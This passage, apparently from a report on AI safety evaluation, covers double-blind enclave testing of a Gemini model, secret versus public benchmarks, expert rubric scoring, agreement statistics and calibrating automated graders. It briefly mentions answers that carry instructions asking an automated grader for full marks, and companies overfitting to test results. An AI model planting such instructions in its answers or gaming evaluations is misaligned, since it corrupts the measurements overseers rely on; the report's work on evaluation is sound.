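1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code.
2. One party starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
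3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts to work with.
5. Each party uploads its real material and code, and may black out secret parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A checking program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
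7. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever of them they chose beforehand.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) states that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few figures.

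The fingerprint depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, and the signed report includes all the measurements. A changed program would produce a different fingerprint. The report shows which software is running, but the parties still have to read the code to learn whether it protects their secrets.

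AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, because Gemini uses proprietary components and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. The uninspected code also wasn't covered by the list of approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its published source, because each build uses private signing keys.

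Google's role is a more serious weakness. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Here Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation, the report that carries the fingerprint. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, which Google commissioned in 2025, mentions that the same cloud system now works with an independent verification service from Intel. A later test might use Intel's service so that it depends less on trusting Google.

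The pilot also does not establish whether the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. The partners published no safety score, so outsiders learned how the method works but not how safe Gemini is. Flash-Lite is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and larger models will need enclaves that span many processors. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

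Double-blind testing does not prevent adaptive overfitting. If AVERI used the same prompts on every new Gemini model and reported the results to Google each time, Google could adapt its models to those results without ever seeing a prompt.

### Should tests be secret or public?

Keeping prompts secret makes it harder for a company to train on a test, but it also stops outsiders from finding the test's faults. Because OpenAI could read the problems in SWE-bench Verified, it could show that the test rejected correct solutions. A secret test may have just as many bad items, and its owner may also have commercial interests. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also sells training data, so the data it supplies to clients may resemble its tests.

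They propose a hybrid that keeps the content private and makes the design public. Content includes the prompts, answers and scoring thresholds. Design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, already works much like this. Its publisher, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI tests because a company can store every prompt it receives, while students remember only a little of an exam.

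Others publish everything and keep adding new prompts to stay ahead of contamination. Anyone can then reproduce a result, but a company can still train on each batch once it is published.

The hybrid seems the better choice for safety tests. However, publishing the design alone wouldn't have exposed SWE-bench's faulty items, and keeping the thresholds secret would let a test's owner change the pass mark unnoticed. Owners could let independent reviewers read a sample of the prompts in confidence, publish the pass mark, and release the whole set once they retire it.

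AILuminate is already close to a hybrid of public and private elements. MLCommons (2026) keeps the benchmark's prompts private but argues that its methods for managing them should be open to scrutiny. In an earlier release, it published 1,200 demonstration prompts, while the benchmark itself uses more than 24,000.

### Retiring and replacing prompts

A test can also become too easy, as OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests did. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from Astra's system card because they had become too easy. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, under which 26 benchmarks had a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects it to degrade too.

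MLCommons therefore plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer separate models, rather than on fixed dates. It draws on item response theory, which exam boards use to analyse questions. In a common version, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. Take two models with abilities of 4 and 5, and set *a* to 1. On a prompt of difficulty 0, they pass 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, a gap of about one point. On a prompt of difficulty 4.5, they pass 38% and 62% of the time, so far fewer prompts of this kind would be enough to tell them apart.

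Removing easy prompts could leave very few prompts on some subjects. MLCommons plans to recalculate after each change how well the set covers its 12 hazard categories, and to commission new prompts where it finds gaps. A safety team might also keep running its retired prompts, because a new model that fails prompts every earlier model passed has a serious problem.

Replacing prompts makes results harder to compare over time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that benchmarks have traditionally reused fixed test sets for this reason. If an old model scored 99% on the retired set and its successor scores 90% on the new one, the team has to rerun the old model to compare them, and it might score only 84% on the new prompts. OpenAI had a similar problem on September 22, less than three weeks after Astra's release, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added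 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

If the old model is no longer available, the team can keep some prompts in both sets to link their scales. But those shared prompts have already guided the most decisions, so a gain on them may be partly overfitting. It is safer to take the linking prompts from a sealed reserve and run them on each model before the company withdraws it.

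## How do experts score open-ended answers?

Keeping prompts secret achieves little if nobody can tell whether the answers are right. Open-ended questions have no answer key, unlike multiple-choice ones. A question about mixing sleeping tablets and wine, for example, has many acceptable answers and many more that get a detail wrong.

Any careful reader can check whether an answer is polite or follows the requested format, but judging it takes professional knowledge when a wrong answer reads as well as a right one. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe 13 kinds of medical error, many of which an outsider would miss. A model might give a blood-pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80, or recommend surgery for an inflamed bowel when the evidence doesn't support it. Crowd workers, hired online in large numbers without professional training, may reward such an answer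 for its confident tone. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that they are also less self-consistent than experts.

Experts can write down some of what they know as criteria for non-experts to apply. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries in Google's search results, relied on criteria written by physicians because its coders had no clinical training. Such criteria work for the facts they cover, but an expert still has to look for errors that nobody foresaw.

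### The protocol

Scoring starts with a written rubric. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes how 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals wrote theirs. Each criterion covers one expected or prohibited behaviour, and no medical claim counts twice. The criterion "Explains the risk and recommends seeing a doctor" breaks the first rule, because a scorer can't correctly mark an answer that does only one of the two.

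The scorers then practise on example answers and discuss the marks they disagree on. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts had to pass an interview, a training course and a quiz.

The team hides which model wrote each answer and shuffles the order, since graders may favour a familiar name or whichever answer they read first. Graders may still recognise a model by its style. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and they warn that graders could have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

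At least two experts should score each answer without seeing each other's marks. If they disagree, another expert reads the answer and the scorers' reasons, then decides the score. In the Chinese project, two independent reviewers settled disputed criteria, and nobody with a direct conflict of interest could take part in the final decision.

### Four scoring formats

A pass/fail mark records whether an answer is good enough. These marks are easy to turn into a pass rate, but a near miss and a terrible answer both count as fails. Pass/fail marking can also be strict when an answer has many parts. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks, includes PhysicianBench, which has 100 patient-record cases and 670 checkpoints. A model completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in that case. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per case, a model that passed each one 90% of the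 time, independently, would complete about half the cases (0.9^6.7 = 49%).

Experts can rate how good an answer is on a point scale, such as 1 to 7, but they use the numbers differently. One doctor's 5 may be another's 6, and a doctor who never gives a 7 lowers the average of every model they score. Each expert should therefore score both the new model and the baseline.

A rubric splits the judgement into smaller ones. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. An invented rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 8 points for listing warning signs, 7 for a correct dose and 5 for asking the child's age, and take away 10 for recommending aspirin. An answer that lists the warning signs and gives the correct dose, but also recommends aspirin,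 scores (8 + 7 − 10) / 20 = 25%. An answer that earns all 20 points and loses none scores 100%, even if it makes a dangerous claim that no criterion covers.

Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. The errors often did not change the score. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80.3% of these reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when they named specific facts to check. In a separate experiment with a very detailed rubric, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties between correct and badly wrong answers from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest pairs.

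In pairwise preference scoring, experts choose the better of two answers. This can reveal small differences that a point scale would miss, but it doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, because experts choose one even when both are dangerous. It also doesn't show how much worse the losing answer is. When experts re-examined the GDPval tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they rated roughly 3% of its failures catastrophic, while their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

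Evaluators can combine a rubric with pass/fail checks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 uses a rubric but gives zero to any solution that fails a blocking check. A safety team could likewise give zero to any answer containing an error that no amount of good advice should offset.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI built HealthBench in 2025 with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). The physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model routinely marks answers against them. To check the model's marking, physicians also judged whether answers met 34 shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these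 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. At least two physicians had judged each answer-criterion pair, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

The successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), covers questions from clinicians rather than patients. Its examples were chosen from 15,079 candidates, and three or more physicians worked on every rubric. OpenMFM (2026), in a review for clinicians also titled *HealthBench Professional*, counts 525 tasks and 190 physicians in 50 countries. One physician holds the conversation with ChatGPT, writes the rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 7. A second reviews the realism, difficulty and rubric, and a final stage resolves anything still unclear. In about a third of the examples, the physician tried to make the model fail.

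Physicians also answered every task themselves, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. They scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI had favoured tasks that were difficult for its own recent models, so the choice of tasks probably didn't create this lead. The rubrics may have helped the models, though, because the people who wrote them had just read a ChatGPT answer and might have rewarded model-like thoroughness that a busy doctor would leave out. The product's lead over the physicians was largest in writing and documentation, where it scored 64.1 to their 32.1.

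A comparison that doesn't depend on those rubrics gave a similar result. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians. The announcement doesn't mention whether the panel knew which responses came from a model.

By September 2026, OpenAI reported these scores, adjusted for answer length:

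| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 64.7 |

The five models are within 2.5 points of each other on the older test but spread over 12.9 points on the newer one.

### GDPval

GDPval compares a model's work directly with a professional's. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, with at least five experts per occupation. The experts, who averaged 14 years of experience, built each task from work they had done, such as a legal document or an engineering design. Each task went through an average of five human reviews.

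For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model produced three attempts per task, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model separately would take one person about a working year.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Artificial Analysis maintains its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, but doesn't count it towards its main index.

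Agreement between the experts averaged 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Two graders who chose between a win and a loss by coin toss would average 50%, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

### Kappa, alpha and AC1

Agreement coefficients are a standard way to correct for agreement that occurs by chance. For example, two experts might each rate the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe.

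| | Expert B: safe | Expert B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: safe | 90 | 4 |
| Expert A: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers, so the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.92. Cohen's kappa compares this with *p*<sub>e</sub>, the agreement expected if each expert handed out the same number of each verdict at random:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Each expert marked 94% of answers safe and 6% unsafe, so *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

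Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement, here 0.08. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected between pairs drawn at random from all 200 ratings, which is 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.113. Alpha is also about 0.29. Its advantage is that it accepts any number of experts, works with missing ratings, and can count a gap between 1 and 7 as worse than one between 6 and 7. Patwardhan and colleagues considered the usual coefficients a poor fit for GDPval's wins, ties and losses, but alpha has a version for ordered scores like these.

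Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories,

*p*<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of answers that the experts marked unsafe. Here that is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, which gives an AC1 of (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

The same ratings therefore look poor by kappa and excellent by AC1. The cause is that failures are rare. When 94% of verdicts are "safe", random marking already produces 88.7% agreement, so only 11.3 points are left in which the experts can show any skill, and their eight disagreements use up most of those. AC1 allows much less for chance when one verdict dominates. Changing the counts while keeping raw agreement at 92% shows what each coefficient responds to:

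| Both safe | Both unsafe | Split | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 4 and 4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 92 | 0 | 4 and 4 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| 46 | 46 | 4 and 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the second row, the experts never agree that an answer is unsafe, but AC1 is still 0.91. A safety team that reported only AC1 would miss that its experts can't identify failures consistently, while a team that reported only kappa might dismiss experts who would do well on a more balanced set of answers.

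The team should publish all four counts and report agreement separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. In the original example, the two experts gave 12 "unsafe" marks in total, and only four of those (33%) matched the other expert's verdict. For "safe" marks, the figure is 96%. With so few unsafe answers, the team should also report a confidence interval for any coefficient. A better remedy is to have the experts rate an additional batch with many more suspected failures.

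Published kappas are also hard to compare because the rate of chance agreement differs between studies. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify rubric criteria. The models agreed 80% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.43 because 65% agreement was expected by chance. HealthBench's own physicians agreed 77.5% of the time and marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance agreement would be about 64.6% and kappa roughly 0.36.

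### What is a noise ceiling?

Disagreement between experts sets a limit, called the noise ceiling, on how closely any scorer can match their verdicts. Suppose every question has a best verdict and each expert independently gives it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 77.5% of the time, *a* is about 87%. A perfect scorer would then agree with a single expert only about 87% of the time, because the expert would be wrong on the rest. It would agree with the majority of three experts about 95% of the time.

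Adding experts raises the ceiling, the highest correlation that any model could reach with their average rating, because their random errors partly cancel out. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) asked people how safe streets looked in photographs and estimated this ceiling at 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also calculates a lower benchmark, the correlation between a typical person's ratings and everyone else's average. A model that passes this benchmark does as well as a typical rater but could still improve.

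OpenAI believes that frontier models are approaching a noise ceiling on HealthBench. Some of the points missing from a score of 58 may be for things that other competent doctors would not want in the answer. Past a certain level, a model can gain those points only by matching the preferences of whoever wrote the rubric. OpenAI's evidence is that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other held-out tests much better than gains on the older versions of HealthBench have. Evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. *InclusionMed* ran eight models on both tests and kept HealthBench Professional, but dropped HealthBench because its scores barely separated the models. The ceiling probably varies between conversations, since Astra still scored 3.5 points higher than Sol on HealthBench's hardest subset.

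### Careless errors and real disagreement

Adding more experts can average out careless mistakes, but it won't settle a question on which the profession is divided. The simplest way to tell carelessness from real disagreement is to have experts score some of the same answers again later. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with people who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. After about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one. If an expert's own score changes that often, a one-point gap between two experts is weak evidence that they hold different views. However, these percentages could have come from as few as eight scores, so the exact rate means little.

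Lin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement among the study's nine experts was legitimate, because judging a market or a new idea involves experience and trade-offs. They also tried to make a small language model imitate each expert. Adding the expert's own written criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. This suggests that people can't fully state the rules they follow, although the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and might have misremembered their reasons.

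In medicine, disagreement between expert scorers doesn't seem to come mainly from a few careless ones. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The adjudicated labels in *JHealthBench-L* also suggest this, since they matched each of the two physicians in a substantial share of disputes. If one physician had been careless, the labels would have matched the other nearly every time.

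Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the rate was still only 13.4%, so doctors can evidently agree that an answer should admit uncertainty. A team can remove some disagreement by adding missing details, such as the patient's age or medicines, to the prompt, unless the test is meant to show whether the model asks for them.

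Most of the variation remains unexplained. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained variation comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, but it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding.

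Teams can reduce this uncertainty by mixing in repeated answers and a few with obvious errors. They can also show each expert the other's reasons and ask both to score again. An expert who overlooked a sentence will usually change the score, while one who views the risk differently will keep it.

### One label or the spread of opinions?

A single consensus label is useful because companies need a score they can compare with a pass mark when deciding whether to release a model, and because adjudication removes plain mistakes. Some questions also have a right answer regardless of how the experts vote. For example, experts can look up a maximum dose, and company policy determines whether the model should discuss a subject at all.

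Keeping every expert's mark makes sense for the same reason as using graded labels on borderline prompts, because a model whose answer matches a respectable minority view isn't simply wrong. Reducing the marks to a consensus can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose ten experts mark two models. Six experts accept model A's answer on every prompt, while all ten accept model B's answers on 60% of prompts and none accept the rest. A scores 100% and B scores 60% by majority vote, but both score 60% by average acceptance. Only the full spread of marks shows that A's answers are always controversial, while B's are usually excellent and sometimes plainly bad. B's failures are also much easier to find and fix.

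A team that stores each expert's marks can report both the marks and a consensus, whereas a team that stores only the consensus loses the marks. It makes sense to adjudicate factual disputes, apply the policy where it gives an answer, and report the spread of marks for matters of professional judgement, such as how readily to send someone with mild chest pain to hospital. Any mark of "dangerous" should go to adjudication even if the other experts disagree, because the one pharmacist on a panel may have noticed a drug interaction that four doctors missed.

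## When can an automated grader stand in for an expert?

One professional would need about a working year to grade one model's work on GDPval's public tasks. A company that tests many snapshots on thousands of prompts can't wait that long, so an automated grader scores most answers and experts score a sample. The experts' scores show how often the automated grader is wrong, and the company can use that error rate to correct the overall score it gives.

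### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an exact check, which is code that compares the result with a known answer or inspects what the model did. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks whose checkers examine the files the model produced and the changes in the connected apps. Exact checks give the same verdict every time, but some verdicts are wrong. A few of Toolathlon's checkers are faulty, for instance because they refer to a code repository that has since been renamed.

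A classifier trained on labelled answers can give one kind of verdict, such as safe or unsafe, quickly and consistently. The team has to retrain it whenever the policy changes, and it may do badly on answers unlike its training data.

The most flexible grader is a general language model with written instructions. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each piece of legal work against expert-written criteria, with a median of 56 per task, and the work passes only if it meets all of them. Fable 5.1 met 91% of the criteria but passed only 19% of the tasks. This rule magnifies small grading errors. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an answer met, independently, a flawless answer to a 56-criterion task would pass only 57% of the time (0.99^56).

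A grading prompt usually contains the conversation, the answer, the relevant part of the policy or rubric, a definition of each verdict, and a few graded examples, preferably borderline ones. It asks for a short reason and then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. It should also tell the grader to ignore any instructions inside the answer, such as a request for full marks.

### Validating a grader against experts

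Experts mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The team uses part of the sample to tune the grader, by rewriting its prompt or trying other models, and keeps the rest to measure the final version. Measuring on the tuning sample would make the grader look better than it is, just as a held-out set overstates the quality of the checkpoint that scored best on it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also calls for separate labels when a team chooses between graders.

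The team needs to know the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good answers it passes. Both can vary by subject, so the team should measure them separately for each category. A grader that catches 95% of bad answers about weapons might catch only 60% of those about self-harm.

A single agreement figure is of limited use for deciding whether a grader can stand in for an expert. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, the grader for HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. But the physicians disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of the judgements, and the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 was too strict or too lenient.

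Bad answers are rare, so experts usually mark a larger share of the flagged answers than of the others, and the team has to weight the results to correct for this. Suppose a grader flags 600 of 10,000 answers. Experts mark 300 of the flagged answers and 500 of the 9,400 that passed, and find 155 bad answers in the first group and 3 in the second. Each flagged answer in the sample represents 2 answers and each of the others represents 18.8, so the full set contains about 310 bad answers that the grader caught and 56 that it missed. Its sensitivity is therefore 310/366, or 85%. Without the weighting, it would appear to be 155/158, or 98%. The weighted specificity is 97%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the three missed answers in the sample.

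### Correcting for known error rates

Let *r* be the true failure rate, *f* the share of answers that the grader flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The grader flags some of the bad answers correctly and some of the good ones by mistake:

*f* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

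*r* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With 6% flagged, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, the true failure rate is 0.03/0.82, or about 3.7%. For 10,000 answers, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 311 | 55 | 366 |
| Good answers | 289 | 9,345 | 9,634 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Although the grader correctly passes 97% of good answers, 48% of its flags are false. With these error rates, the raw score overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 17% and understates it when the true rate is above 17%.

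Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add an interval that allows for uncertainty in the two constants. Leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the standard error is

SE = √( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*<sub>good</sub> + *r*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*<sub>bad</sub> ) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

where *n* is the number of answers the grader marked, and *m*<sub>good</sub> and *m*<sub>bad</sub> are the numbers of good and bad answers on which experts measured its accuracy. If the two constants were known exactly, the 95% interval for the example would run from 3.1% to 4.2%. If experts measured them on 300 good answers and 100 bad ones, it runs from 1.3% to 6.0%. Almost all of the extra width comes from the specificity, because a small error in it affects thousands of good answers. With 1,000 good answers instead of 300, the interval would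 narrow to between 2.3% and 5.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

The team could also skip the grader and have experts mark 400 random answers. That would give a standard error of 0.94 points, compared with 1.2 for the calibrated grader, which also took 400 expert labels. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be to give the smaller error. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the failure rate is 50%, which is the easiest case. By the same formula, a failure rate of 3.7% requires about 97%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

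A calibrated grader can still save work overall, because the team can use it on later test sets without new expert labels, as long as its error rates stay the same.

### Certifying a failure rate

A company may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. Feng and colleagues describe a test for this that caps the chance of approving a model whose true failure rate is over the limit. If the limit is 5%, the grader above would flag a model exactly at the limit at a rate of 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.05 = 7.1%. To pass, a model's flagged rate has to be far enough below 7.1% that luck is an unlikely explanation.

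The threshold is set 1.645 standard errors below 7.1% to keep the chance of wrongly approving a model near 5%. If the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 6.7% and the model with 6% flagged would pass. With 300 good and 100 bad labelled answers, the threshold drops to 5.5% and the same model fails. With 1,000 good answers, it rises to 6.1%, just enough for the model to pass. A model that meets the standard can therefore fail because there are too few expert labels.

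The guarantee relies on approximations that become less accurate when the experts have seen only a few failures, which is common in safety testing. Feng and colleagues found that methods based on prediction-powered inference usually recognised acceptable models more often than their test did. They prefer their test because it shows what kind of mistake the grader makes.

### Prediction-powered inference

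In prediction-powered inference, the grader marks everything, experts mark a random sample of the same answers, and the team adds the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the grader's. With 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one,

estimate = grader's rate on all answers + average of (expert − grader) on the sample

Suppose the grader flags 6% of 10,000 answers as bad. In a random sample of 500 of them, it flags 35 (7%), while experts find 21 bad ones (4.2%). The grader's rate in the sample is 2.8 percentage points too high, so the estimated share of bad answers among all 10,000 is 6.0 − 2.8 = 3.2%.

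This simple version can be worse than ignoring the grader. If 18 of the 35 flags are correct, its standard error is 0.92 points, against 0.90 for the experts' sample alone, because the false flags add noise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight, λ, that depends on how well it tracks the experts:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample)

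The best weight here is about 0.5, which gives 4.2 + 0.5 × (6.0 − 7.0) = 3.7%. The sample happened to contain more flagged answers than usual, and the correction removes part of the resulting error. The standard error falls to 0.70 points, about what the team would get if experts marked 830 answers without a grader.

Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the sample scored by experts has a different failure rate from the test, for example because the team reused labels from a harder set. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the failure rates differ, but only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. For a release decision, a team can usually draw a fresh random sample from each model's answers, so prediction-powered inference is the safer choice.

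### When the grader's accuracy differs between models

When two models are scored by the same imperfect grader, its errors can partly cancel in the comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's biases cancel when they are the same before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. If sensitivity and specificity are constant, however, the difference in flagged rates equals the true difference multiplied by (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). With the grader above, a true gap of 2 points would appear as 1.6, which is too small but in the right direction.

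But a new model may write differently from the baseline. Suppose both models have a true failure rate of 3.7%, but the new one adds blunt warnings that the grader sometimes misclassifies as harmful content. The grader's specificity falls from 97% to 96% on the new model only, so it flags 7.0% of the new model's answers and 6.0% of the baseline's. Correcting both figures with the grader's error rates on the baseline widens the gap, giving 4.8% for the new model and 3.7% for the baseline.

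*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where an answer key gives the true scores. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and Mistral Large graded their answers without the key. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a useless one) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

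| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. With PPI++, the right model came out ahead, but by too much. No company should use a grader this poor, but the results were also misleading on the maths questions, where the grader did better. The true difference there was only 0.3 points, but Gemma came out 4.6 points behind on the raw grades and 8.9 points behind after the shared correction, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with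 intervals, before relying on any shared correction.

### Can the grader replace one of the experts?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether an automated grader represents a group of experts as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three people who have marked the same 50 to 100 answers.

The team leaves out one person, say physician A, and checks on each answer whether the grader or A agrees more with the remaining physicians. Suppose that they tie on 80 of 100 answers, the grader does better on 10 and A does better on 10. Each then does at least as well as the other on 90%. Because an expert's time costs more, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from A's figure. With an allowance of 10 points, the question is whether the grader's 90% is significantly above 80%. The test statistic is

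*t* = (0.90 − 0.90 − 0.10) / (0.45/√100) = −2.2

which is significant at the 5% level, so the grader beats A. The team repeats this for each physician, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the grader if it beats at least half of them. The size of the allowance matters a lot, because without one an equally good grader would rarely pass.

On nine of ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompting technique that passed. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, so a current grader would probably do better.

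The test can be misleading when failures are rare. In the earlier example, two experts each passed 94 of 100 answers and agreed with each other on 92. A program that passed everything would agree with each expert on 94, so it might qualify to replace either one without ever finding a bad answer. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels, and a safety team should use it or add more suspected failures to the sample.

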